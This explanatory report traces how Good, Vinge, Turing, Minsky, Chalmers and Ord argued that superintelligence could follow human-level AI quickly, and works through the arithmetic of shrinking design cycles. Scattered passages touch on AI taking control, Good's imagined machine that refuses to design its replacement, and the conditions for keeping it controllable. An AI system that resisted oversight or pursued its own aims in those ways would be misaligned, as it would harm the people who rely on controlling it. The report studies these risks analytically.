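# I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and the claim that superintelligence would follow human-level AI almost at once

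## The claim and the two steps inside it

Some writers on artificial intelligence predict that once a machine can think about as well as a person, machines that think far better than any person will follow almost at once. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave a modern version of the claim, writing that human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems whose abilities far exceed those of humanity as a whole. Writers' estimates of how long this would take range from decades to hours. People usually trace the idea to I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, though neither forecast a number of hours.

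I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked on cryptography with Alan Turing during the Second World War, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine much cleverer than any human could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" but did not say how long it would take.

Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era "shortly after". He mentions a timescale of hours only when describing the fiction of another novelist, Greg Bear.

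### Why the length matters

Suppose the transition from human-level machines to vastly superior ones took ten years. Developers would release a series of machines, each somewhat more capable than the last, and engineers could correct the faults people found in one before building the next. If the transition took a weekend, nobody would have time for this, and the first machine anyone could study carefully might already be more intelligent than the people studying it.

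In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that help build their successors. He argues that larger jumps in ability between released models would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems. He also expects abilities to advance faster than safety research and deliberation inside the companies. A developer a few months ahead of a rival would have a much larger lead in capability than it would today. The remedies he lists include limits on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at set levels. These remedies assume a process slow enough for somebody to notice that a level has been reached and order a pause.

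The danger would remain if the transition took years rather than hours. Ord points out that if machines made AI research only ten times faster, without any intelligence explosion, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### What the terms mean

In this report, *human-level AI* means a machine that can do the intellectual work a typical capable human can do. *Superintelligence* means a machine far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work. Definitions of both terms vary. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set the human level at the intelligence of an average human and defined superintelligence as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

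In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define human-level AI as matching the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first machine to reach that level to be superhuman at many tasks already. To count as superintelligent, a machine must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Good set a lower bar for his *ultraintelligent machine*, which must far surpass all the intellectual activities of any one human.

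The length of the gap depends on these choices. A machine might pass Good's threshold years before it passed DeepMind's, so two people who agreed about every event could still report different intervals. Any figure for the gap therefore needs a note of whose thresholds it uses.

*Takeoff* is the common word for the period from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People call a takeoff "hard" if it is very short and "soft" if it lasts years or more. *Singularity* has two senses. Vinge meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Mathematicians mean a point at which some quantity grows past every limit, and Ord uses the word only in the mathematical sense.

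### Two steps, two arguments

The claim has two steps. The *first step* runs from a human-level machine to the first superintelligent one, which people design, perhaps with help from human-level machines. The *second step*, which Good called the intelligence explosion, runs from there to machines far beyond it. Each is designed by its predecessor, which is better at the job than any of the people who worked on the first step.

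Chalmers argued for the two steps separately. His first step ends at a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence as defined above, but the same division applies here. To get past the human level, he relies on an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. So if people reach human-level AI with such a method, they should soon be able to go beyond it.

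Not every way of creating human-level intelligence is extendible. Ordinary reproduction does it all the time, but Chalmers observes that getting better at reproduction would not give us genius babies. Copying a brain in software, neuron by neuron, has the same weakness, since a more faithful copy is still a copy of the same mind. Chalmers grants that copied minds on fast computers might still speed up the search for a better method. The first step therefore depends on how people made the human-level machine.

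Chalmers follows Good on the second step. A machine more intelligent than its makers can design a more intelligent machine than they could, the new machine can do the same, and intelligence keeps increasing. This argument assumes what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack.

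He gives an example of how it might fail. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

Each step needs its own support. If the method is extendible but the returns on design effort diminish as in that example, people soon get a machine somewhat better than themselves and then progress stalls. If the proportionality thesis is true but people need forty years to get from a human-level machine to a superintelligent one, an explosion comes only after that long first step. Good's reasoning starts from an ultraintelligent machine that already exists, so it cannot be used to estimate how long it will take to build one. Vinge wrote that superior machines would come "shortly thereafter" once human equivalence was possible, but he gave no argument for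 this claim about the first step.

The recursion by itself does not make the second step quick either. Chalmers acknowledges this. His argument for that step leaves out the words "soon after", and to restore them he adds the premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain. He defines "soon after" loosely as "within decades", though he allows that "within years" would not be unreasonable and that some people would say days or less for the second step.

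More recent definitions often include speed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which then does the same "faster and better than the last time". This definition requires each round to be faster than the one before, but doesn't specify how long a round takes or how much faster the next one is. The paper also describes AI researchers as divided over whether such an explosion is possible.

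### The arithmetic of shrinking design cycles

Call the time one generation of machine needs to design, build and teach the next a *design cycle*. Ord's name for it is the generation time. Let the first cycle take a time T, and let each later cycle take a fraction r of the one before, with r less than 1. The total is

T + Tr + Tr² + Tr³ + …

Everything after the first term is the whole series over again, scaled down by r. If S is the total, then S = T + rS, and so

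S = T / (1 − r).

Infinitely many cycles can fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, worked out the best-known example in 1985, and both Ord and Chalmers retell it. Suppose computer speeds double every two years, and machines then take over designing the chips. The first doubling still takes two years, but the designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The first cycle length T is two years and the ratio r between successive cycles is one half, so the total is four years. Chalmers calls this a *speed explosion* and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, because machines could keep getting faster without becoming more intelligent.

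Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on the total. If each cycle is only 10 per cent shorter than the last (r = 0.9), the same two-year first cycle gives a total of 20 years. For the total to be 100 hours at r = ½, the first cycle must take 50 hours.

Real machines would need only enough cycles to get far ahead, not an endless series. Two of Chalmers's illustrative numbers, a gain of 10 per cent per generation and a target of a hundred times human intelligence, together imply 49 cycles. This arithmetic ignores the hard question of what "10 per cent more intelligent" would mean. The table applies several patterns of shrinkage to those 49 cycles.

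| How the cycles shrink | First three cycles | Time for 49 cycles | Time for endless cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 24, 24, 24 months | 98 years | no limit |
| Each 10 per cent shorter | 24, 21.6, 19.4 months | 19.9 years | 20 years |
| The nth cycle takes 1/n of the first | 24, 12, 8 months | 9 years | no limit |
| Each half the last, but never under one month | 24, 12, 6 months | 7.5 years | no limit |
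| Each half the last | 24, 12, 6 months | 4 years | 4 years |
| Each half the last, from a 50-hour start | 50, 25, 12.5 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |

The process accelerates in every row except the top one, and the times range from 100 hours to almost 20 years. Acceleration alone therefore doesn't determine how long the process takes. Anyone who gives a duration has to argue for the length of the first cycle and for the assumption that the cycles keep shrinking.

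Whether the answer comes out in hours or in years depends mostly on the length of the first cycle, T. The total cannot be shorter than T, whatever r is, and at r = ½ the first cycle takes half of the total. For the whole series to fit into 100 hours, the first machine has to produce its successor within days, when its advantage over the people who made it is smallest. A 50-hour first cycle is about 350 times shorter than Solomonoff's two years, and anyone who expects the series to take hours has to explain that speedup. Much faster hardware might speed up the thinking that much, but a design cycle also includes building and teaching the next machine, which would have to speed up as well. The sum also starts only when machines take over the design work, so any time people spend on the first step before that is additional.

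Larger gains per cycle shorten the process, though less than one might expect. If each generation were twice as intelligent as the one before, a hundredfold gain would take seven cycles, or 14 years at a steady two years per cycle.

Persistence is harder to establish. As Ord explains, if the length of the nth cycle is proportional to 1/n, the cycles get shorter forever but their total time grows without limit. He also thinks there is very likely a minimum cycle time. Some of the loops by which AI might improve AI, such as rewriting the software scaffold around a fixed model, take seconds. Improving the training of the underlying model takes months, and developing a successor to the ultraviolet machines that print today's chips could take decades. The very short loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system better, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing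 else changes. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while the cycles shorten, become a fast but steady exponential when they cannot shorten further, and finally level off.

Ord points out that whether such a process runs away depends on its whole course, so measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out without strong assumptions about what comes next. In the table, for example, halving without a floor and halving with a one-month floor give the same first five cycles and first differ in the sixth. Ord still thinks cycle time is worth tracking, and he suggests that governments might require the leading AI laboratories to report theirs, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

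## 1951 to 1962: Turing's remark and Good's first versions of the argument

When the claim first appeared, no machine had yet helped to design another, so nobody could measure how long a design cycle took. The earliest writers reasoned instead from brains, schooling and the behavior of large systems. They also meant different lengths of time when they said that something would happen quickly.

### Turing's two radio talks

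Turing (1951) presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He thought it probable that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because the machines would never die and could converse with each other to sharpen their wits. He concluded that at some stage we would have to expect them to take control.

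Turing put no figure on "not long", and his reasons don't imply one. A machine that learned at a human pace and never died would eventually overtake people, but only after learning for longer than a person can. Machines that talked to each other could overtake people sooner. If many machines each learned something different and shared it, each would know more than it could have learned alone, and the speed of the gain would depend on how many there were and how fast they talked. Turing did not mention machines that design better machines, which is Good's mechanism. His interval also starts earlier than Good's, running from the first thinking machines, which might be well below human level, to machines cleverer than we are.

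In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May, Turing (1951) guessed that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely hard to distinguish from a human being. He was much vaguer about when machines might surpass us, a danger he called "remote but not astronomically remote". If it came at all, he thought, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He could therefore allow for a very long wait before machines matched us and still expect them to surpass us soon afterwards.

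Turing also said in *Can Digital Computers Think?* that programming a machine to think should be closely related to teaching. Good agreed, and this view is a problem for any forecast of a fast transition because teaching takes time.

### Von Neumann's "singularity"

In the 1958 memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and the changes it brought to human life. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its present form. Ulam did not date the conversation, and the wording is Ulam's own. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. If Ulam meant the term strictly, it suggests a future that nobody can extrapolate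 to, more than a quantity that shoots upwards.

The passage follows Ulam's description of von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science, and it does not mention machine intelligence. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology?*, is also about technology in general. He thought the world had become too small and too badly organised for the progress under way, because the industrial revolution had run out of new territory to expand into. Neither text discusses the time between a human-level machine and a superintelligent one.

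Von Neumann came nearer to Good's idea in lectures he gave in 1949. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser posted under that username, quotes him on a "critical size" for automata, or self-operating machines. Below that size an automaton can only build simpler ones, but above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton building others more complex than itself. This has the same form as the second step, with complexity in place of intelligence, but it doesn't imply that the growth is fast. Living things have been producing more complex descendants for billions of years, and von Neumann's "explosive" seems to mean that the growth need not stop.

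### Good in 1951 and 1958

Good touched on the subject in 1951, in a review of a book on computers by the physicist Douglas Hartree for the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. Hartree had called the question of whether machines would ever think for themselves "exciting" and kept an open mind about it. Good agreed that it was exciting, since a nearly human or perhaps superhuman machine could become "a modern oracle". He guessed that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming. He took the matter no further, remarking that such speculations would not suit the matter-of-fact style of the book. He did not mention an explosion or say how fast the change would happen. But he already had the idea that a machine becomes superior when it can work on itself, and he pictured it passing from below the human level to above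 it with no stage in between.

Good said much more on 17 December 1958, in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in New York State, which IBM printed the following June. Most of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) concerns the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to train by reward. Near the end, Good wrote that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could use it to design an even better one. At that point an "explosion" would "clearly occur". People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

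Good's last paragraph gives a reason for expecting the gap to be short, which he did not repeat in 1962. He thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". If so, there would be "only a very short transition period" between having no very good machine and having plenty of superb ones.

The comparison seems to be with nuclear fission. A lump of uranium slightly below the critical mass does very little, but a slightly larger one explodes. If brains behaved like this, engineers would build a series of disappointing machines, each somewhat larger than the last, until one worked and designed its own replacement. People would have no period of moderately clever machines in which to learn how to handle them.

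Good did not define the critical size, say how short "very short" was, or offer evidence that intelligence has such a threshold. Animals suggest that it doesn't, since brains far smaller than ours are useful to them. In 1962 Good allowed that machines with only "a modicum of intelligence" might be fantastically useful for finding information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no part of intelligence works until nearly all of it does.

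He also believed that people could lengthen the transition through their choice of research. Researchers were already simulating parts of intelligence on ordinary computers, with programs that played draughts and proved theorems. Good called this work especially important because it would give human beings "a chance to adapt to the future situation". By this reasoning, a field that progressed through many weak but useful programs would have a longer transition than one that waited for a single artificial brain to reach full size.

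### The lizard, the baby and Newton

Good's 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, in the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*, described the route to the explosion in more detail. He doubted that clever programming alone would be enough. He thought engineers might have to build machines with partly random networks resembling the brain's, and combine them with an ordinary computer. He used a series of animals to work out how much brain to build.

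The series starts with a machine that has the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard and can't play draughts. Good evidently used *latent* to mean a capacity for learning before any learning has taken place, because the next two machines in the series are babies. He thought building the lizard machine was the main problem. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only a million were in human form. If evolutionary time measures difficulty, evolution had done nearly all the difficult work before humans existed.

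According to Good, the lizard is handicapped by its small brain, so anyone who could build the lizard machine could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense. "With a further small percentage increase in cost", he argued, they would reach "the baby Newton and better".

People would then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it is constructed and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an explosive development in science. Machines could tackle the most difficult problems, and human scientists might have to take a lesser role. If a selfish machine refused to design its replacement, he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

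The assumption that brain size separates one animal in the series from the next is doubtful. The million years that Good cites cover only human evolution, whereas the step from lizard to baby includes the whole evolution of mammals. He had also told his IBM audience that the chimpanzee has almost as many neurons in its cortex as we have. If that is right, extra neurons do not explain the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, and builders who simply enlarged the lizard's brain might end up with a very large brain that had only an ape's abilities. The assumption is safer for the step from baby to baby Newton, because Newton belonged to the same species as everybody else and his brain required no new design.

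Good measured all these steps in money. If money is what holds a project back, the small percentage difference in cost between the baby and the baby Newton means that anyone who could afford the first could soon afford the second, so machines of average and exceptional talent would appear at nearly the same time. In 1965 Good made a similar claim about going beyond the human level, guessing that doubling the cost would be enough. If the obstacle is instead not knowing how to organise a larger brain, we can infer little about the delay from the price.

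### What "every month" refers to

In the 1962 essay, Good predicted "giant strides every month" on many urgent problems, giving medicine and information retrieval as examples. He explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". In the same note, he referred readers to the 1951 review and the IBM lecture.

Both remarks describe the progress of science once the machines are at work. Neither gives the time a machine would need to produce its successor, and the essay follows the redesign through only one round, so the month is not the length of a design cycle. Science could make giant strides every month with machines that never improved, if there were enough of them and they were good enough. The definition in the note is looser still, since a science that advanced three times as fast as any before it might meet it.

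Good expected some of the speed to come from cooperation. The machines would communicate so closely that they could act as one, whereas human committees have to rely on "the slow medium of speech". This is close to Turing's second reason.

Medicine is an awkward example of monthly progress because testing whether a treatment prevents relapse within five years takes five years, however clever the machine that proposed it. Information retrieval and mathematics have no such delay, so the pace after the intelligence explosion might differ greatly between subjects.

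### How long the schooling would take

The baby Newton would need an education between being built and being asked for a design, and Good did not say how long this would take. He did compare training such a machine to training a baby. Its teachers would begin with demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement, then move on to talking.

Newton was in his early twenties when he did his first great work in mathematics. If a machine needed the same schooling at the same pace, it would take about twenty years to produce its first useful design, which would delay the intelligence explosion. But Good also expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. A machine that learned faster by the same factor would need only about ten and a half minutes.

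The true figure would depend on how much of the schooling needed a human teacher, because people demonstrate and talk at human speed. Even if the machine did everything else a million times faster, a twenty-year education would take about 73 days if one hundredth of it had to go at the teacher's pace, and two years if one tenth did. Faster components would hardly shorten these totals, because almost all of the time would be spent with the teacher. In 1965 Good wanted the machine to handle ordinary language very well so that its instructor could teach it rapidly. That would shorten the lessons but still require an instructor.

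If the next, larger machine also starts as a baby, it needs an education too, and every design cycle includes a period of schooling. Machines might take over as teachers and speed this up, or engineers might copy what one machine had learned into the next. Good discussed neither possibility in the essay. Without one of them, schooling sets a minimum length for each cycle, which keeps a series of shrinking cycles from adding up to a short total.

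### Objections in the same pages

Good admitted that his expectations might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines limited by such a ceiling would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of their work would look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. In that case the main hope of an explosive development would lie with "specially bred men and women". This would be slow, because each generation of geniuses would have to grow up before it could help with the next. Good thought it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that the ceiling did not exist, but he gave no argument for this. He also suggested that a ceiling might exist only until the specially bred geniuses began working on it.

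Good discussed another difficulty in a note. A brain with more than a certain number of real or artificial neurons might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", as businesses and countries can grow too large. This would explain why people associate genius with madness and why human beings are not much cleverer than they are. Good preferred to explain the association by the fact that adults often maltreat geniuses and madmen in childhood. He explained the limit on human intelligence by suggesting that neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and that a larger head would make a person top-heavy.

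If he was right about the head and the neuron, the limits on human brains come from the body and would not apply to a machine. That removes one piece of evidence for an organisational limit, but it doesn't show that a brain ten times the size of ours would work. An organisational limit would especially affect the second step, because each new machine in Good's scheme is larger than its designer, and the gains would shrink as the machines grew.

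Good reported R. A. Fairthorne's warning that tests of artificial neural networks may be very misleading when the networks have too few components, much as a small model of a structure can behave differently from the full-sized one. The success or failure of a lizard machine would then be only weak evidence about whether a baby machine was within reach.

The last objection appears in a bracketed paragraph at the end of the essay, signed "A. Ed." and apparently written by one of the volume's other editors. The editor suggested that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress. The example was psychical research, where many able scientists had worked for decades without a decisive result. Human investigators might even have an advantage there, because they could get clues from experiences that nobody can translate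 into machine language. The example is poor, since the lack of results may only mean that there is nothing to find. The general point limits Good's claim that science as a whole would explode, but it would not prevent machines from getting better at designing machines, unless that turned out to be one of the intractable problems.

### 1978

Good guessed, "for what it is worth," that "all this" would happen in 1978. The date agrees with his IBM lecture, where he had estimated that a really useful artificial brain, if developed within a century at all, would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". Counted from December 1958, that means 1978, with a range from 1972 to 1988. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, transcribes the cost in the 1962 essay as 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million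 to $5 billion.

"All this" covers the building of the machine, its education, the explosion in science and a good deal of politics. Good hoped that the world would end up with a single oracle under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two machines, he imagined the machines meeting at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and deciding to join together. He foresaw unemployment, and overpopulation as disease disappeared, which would take years to develop. He gave one date for the whole sequence, and in the earlier lecture he put the uncertainty at many years either way. The gap between the first human-level machine and the explosion could be several years or a few days and still fit inside that margin.

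## 1965: Good's ultraintelligent machine and the "last invention"

Good's most quoted statement of the argument began as two talks, one in October 1962 at a conference on biocommunication in Los Angeles and the other in January 1963 at a meeting of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He finished a draft in April 1963, amended it slightly in May 1964 and published it in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, which bibliographers date to either 1965 or 1966. He drafted it within about a year of the essay in which he guessed 1978, and most of the ideas are the same. He mainly changed what he claimed about cost and how he dated the machine.

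### Four pages out of fifty-eight

Good devoted about four of the chapter's 58 pages to ultraintelligent machines and their value. Most of the rest is a theory of how brains store memories and meanings. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a huge network of artificial neurons, and he thought its designers would need to understand more about the brain, thought, or both. Good later recalled that he had thought neural networks "as likely as programming" to lead to an intelligent machine, as quoted in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the documentary filmmaker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013).

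Good started from a 1949 proposal by the psychologist Donald Hebb that neurons which often fire together come to act as a group, called a *cell assembly*. Good added smaller groups, which he called subassemblies. After a thought ends, some of its subassemblies keep firing for a while, which makes some thoughts more likely to come next than others. On this theory, a statement's meaning to a listener is the set of subassemblies it leaves active.

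Good argued that storing meanings takes less space than storing sentences. If people can express each idea in a hundred different sentences, a brain that stored ideas would need a hundredth of the storage of a brain that stored sentences, and a ten-thousandth of the links between associated pairs. He cared about the saving because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be extremely expensive.

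This theory contributes to the first step of the transition, the one people have to carry out themselves. Good did not give a design for the machine. He predicted that it would not reach the drawing board until many people had "talked big" and others had "built small", and that designers would find the right settings by successive approximation. All he wrote about later machines was that ultraintelligent machines would design them, on principles he could not guess.

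How long the machine's education would take depends partly on how its artificial synapses, the connections between neurons, change strength. Good proposed that each synapse should have a fixed set of possible strengths, with a small chance of moving up one step after a successful use and a small chance of moving down with disuse. He wanted the chances small because the strengths would otherwise change too quickly for the machine to be useful. If the chance were one in a hundred, for instance, a synapse would need a hundred successful uses on average to move up one step. Fast components could get through these repetitions quickly if the machine were only rehearsing sentences. But Good also thought education would be easier if the machine were "somewhat of a robot", because a robot's activity is concrete. A robot that learns by handling objects has to wait for the objects to move.

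### The argument step by step

The famous argument takes up one paragraph. In outline, Good reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
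5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Because the definition places the machine far above the cleverest person from the start, all five lines concern the second step.

The third line holds if the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, because a better designer than people could then improve on it. But Good compared the machine with "any man", and no single man would have designed it. A machine that surpassed every individual designer might still fall short of the large organisation that built it, in which case it would speed up that organisation's work without being able to replace it. Several copies might do better, but nobody could afford many at the prices Good had in mind. Google DeepMind's much higher standard, which compares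 the machine with a huge team of experts, avoids this problem but makes the first step longer.

Even without the gap in the argument, an endless series of better machines need not be an explosion. Good's first three lines are also true in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, where each machine is better than the last but the total improvement stays small. To rule that case out, we need to know the returns on design effort, which Good did not discuss in the paragraph.

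Good also left out everything that would determine the length of a design cycle, such as making and paying for the parts, assembling them and educating the finished machine. In his 1962 essay he wrote of "giant strides every month", but the 1965 paragraph gives no such rate, and the "then" in "there would then unquestionably be" indicates a consequence, not a date. Only the word "explosion" suggests speed, and by Good's loose 1962 definition an explosive process could last many years.

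The word "could" leaves open whether a machine able to design its successor would want to. Good answered, as he had in 1962, that a machine reluctant to do so could improve itself instead. In 1965 he added that it could do this by acquiring new equipment, which again takes money and time.

### A date for the machine

Good concluded that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a later and vaguer estimate than the guess of 1978 it replaced. He expected that by about 1980 people working very closely with computers would achieve feats impressive enough to attract large grants for further development, so the machine itself would presumably arrive some years after that.

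The partnership between people and computers is also hard to reconcile with the critical-size argument in Good's IBM lecture, because he now described a long period in which much weaker machines were useful. The computer would supply speed and accuracy, and the person would supply imagination. He noted that much of what passes for imagination in chess is routine to a master, which implies that machines could take over imaginative work gradually. He recalled the mathematician M. H. A. Newman's 1946 suggestion that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". He did not repeat the lecture's remark about a very short transition.

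Good's date is for the first ultraintelligent machine. He gave no date for a human-level machine, so the time between the two can't be estimated from it.

### "At double the cost"

Good's argument has only one sentence about the first step, from a human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one. In August 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good heard a similar remark at the engineers' meeting in January. He agreed that a machine capable only of ordinary intellectual attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, then "at double the cost" the machine could be ultraintelligent.

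This is a large claim, because the cheaper machine has ordinary abilities while the more expensive one far surpasses Newton at mathematics and everyone else at every intellectual activity. Good did not explain why doubling the cost should be enough, or whether the extra money would buy more neurons, faster ones or better ones.

The most natural reading is that it would buy more neurons, since he priced the machine by the neuron. But a few paragraphs later he cited an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as we do. If twice the human number were enough for ultraintelligence, whales should already have it. Good noticed this and joked that perhaps some of them do. A whale's brain may use its neurons for other things, or lack the organisation of a human brain, but then neither the number of neurons nor the price of doubling it is a good guide to intelligence.

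Good's 1962 essay had promised that the baby Newton "and better" would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. The two claims are compatible, since a machine that far surpasses all human beings would be a bigger advance than a baby Newton. But there are no examples beyond Newton's level, and the jump from a few per cent to a factor of two seems to be a guess.

To turn a doubled cost into a length of time, we have to assume something about funding or prices. Suppose an institute with a steady income needs ten years to pay for the machine of ordinary intelligence. It will need another ten to pay for the second half of the price. If the institute instead has a fixed budget and the price of components halves every two years, the sum that buys the ordinary machine today will buy the ultraintelligent one in two years. A government that could pay the whole price at once would wait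 only as long as it took to build and teach the machine. The same ratio of costs is therefore consistent with a gap of ten years, two years or a few months, and Good chose none of them. Nobody had data to test how ability grows with spending until decades later.

Bowden's objection also suggests that perhaps nobody would build a human-level machine as a separate stage. If such a machine is a waste of money and twice the money buys something incomparably better, a sensible sponsor would spend double from the start. The first step would then have no measurable length, because there would be no human-level machine to measure it from. This assumes that the designers would know in advance how to use the extra money. Engineers who "built small" first, as Good expected, would pass through the lower levels whether or not those machines paid for themselves.

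### Minsky's threshold

About a year after Good's paper appeared, the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky made a similar prediction from a different starting point. *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage from the September 1966 issue of Scientific American. Minsky wrote that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. He saw no inherent reason why a machine should lack these. He thought the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people had written programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he predicted, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin.

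*The Mind of the Machine*, an essay that quotes more of the article, includes Minsky's prediction that consciousness, intuition and "intelligence" would begin to appear as the machine improved. His process therefore starts below human level and passes through it, whereas Good's starts far above it. Minsky thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as we are "and then stop".

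Minsky therefore had a reason for a short first step that Good lacked in 1965. A program already improving itself as it approached human level would probably pass it fairly quickly. How quickly would depend on how fast it was improving by then, and Minsky offered no estimate beyond the word "rapid". Nor did he explain why a rudimentary understanding of its own workings should be enough to keep a program improving. It might find a few improvements of the kind it could recognise and then get stuck until people gave it a better model of itself. His remark that existing programs could improve only simpler ones recalls von Neumann's automata below the critical size. Like von Neumann, he gave no way of telling how far away the threshold was, and he admitted that this was hard to say.

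### Keyneses, neurons and pulses

Good had to persuade his readers that an enormously expensive machine would be worth the money. He measured its value in *keyneses*, after the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom C. F. Carter had estimated to have been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, and Good suggested a megakeynes, or £100,000 trillion. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant.

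He then estimated that for $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron, engineers might simulate all the neurons of a brain "and of a whole man". This implies ten billion neurons, of which he put about five billion in the cerebral cortex. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes, or £100 million (about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time). At his price, that would buy 28 million neurons, fewer than three for every thousand in the brain.

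Good evidently did not think the machine needed a complete artificial brain. In his conclusions he wrote of a machine with "millions of units" working in parallel, which a millikeynes could pay for. That sum is also within the range he had given in 1962. But if no one would provide more than a millikeynes, the doubled cost had to fit within it. A project that spent the whole sum on a machine of ordinary intelligence would have to ask its sponsors for the same amount again, and the time they took to agree would be part of the gap.

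On these figures, a sponsor who stakes a thousandth of a Keynes to win a million of them breaks even with only a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that the machine's value is negative. If it might be worth minus a megakeynes, the sponsor has to know how likely it is to be good as well as how likely it is to work, and a better chance of building it could make the project a worse bet.

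Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, which he thought would make them "say a million" times faster than the brain. He used the figure to argue that speed would not be enough, though a reader might easily turn it into an estimate of how long the step to superintelligence would take. A computer that did one thing at a time, a million times faster than a neuron, could at best do the work of a million neurons. The cortex has five thousand times that many, each with thousands of connections. So he thought it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be *ultraparallel*, with a vast number of elements working at once. He suggested giving each element a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two elements would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and the accuracy of the tuning would set the strength of the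 connection.

He was not certain about this either. A brain may need many operations to make up for its unreliable neurons, so a machine made of reliable parts might manage with fewer.

A machine with as many elements as the brain has neurons would keep the full million-fold speed advantage, but Good never claimed that anyone would build one. A machine with fewer elements would use some or all of its extra speed to compensate for the shortfall.

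Good also imagined that the machine would later teach its instructor. He estimated that a man cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers could already store that many without much difficulty. The hard part was retrieving the right statement at the right moment, which is why he spent so many pages on recall.

### How the "last invention" lost its condition

Good's sentence about the last invention is often quoted without its condition. He wrote that people would need to invent nothing more after the first ultraintelligent machine only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction.

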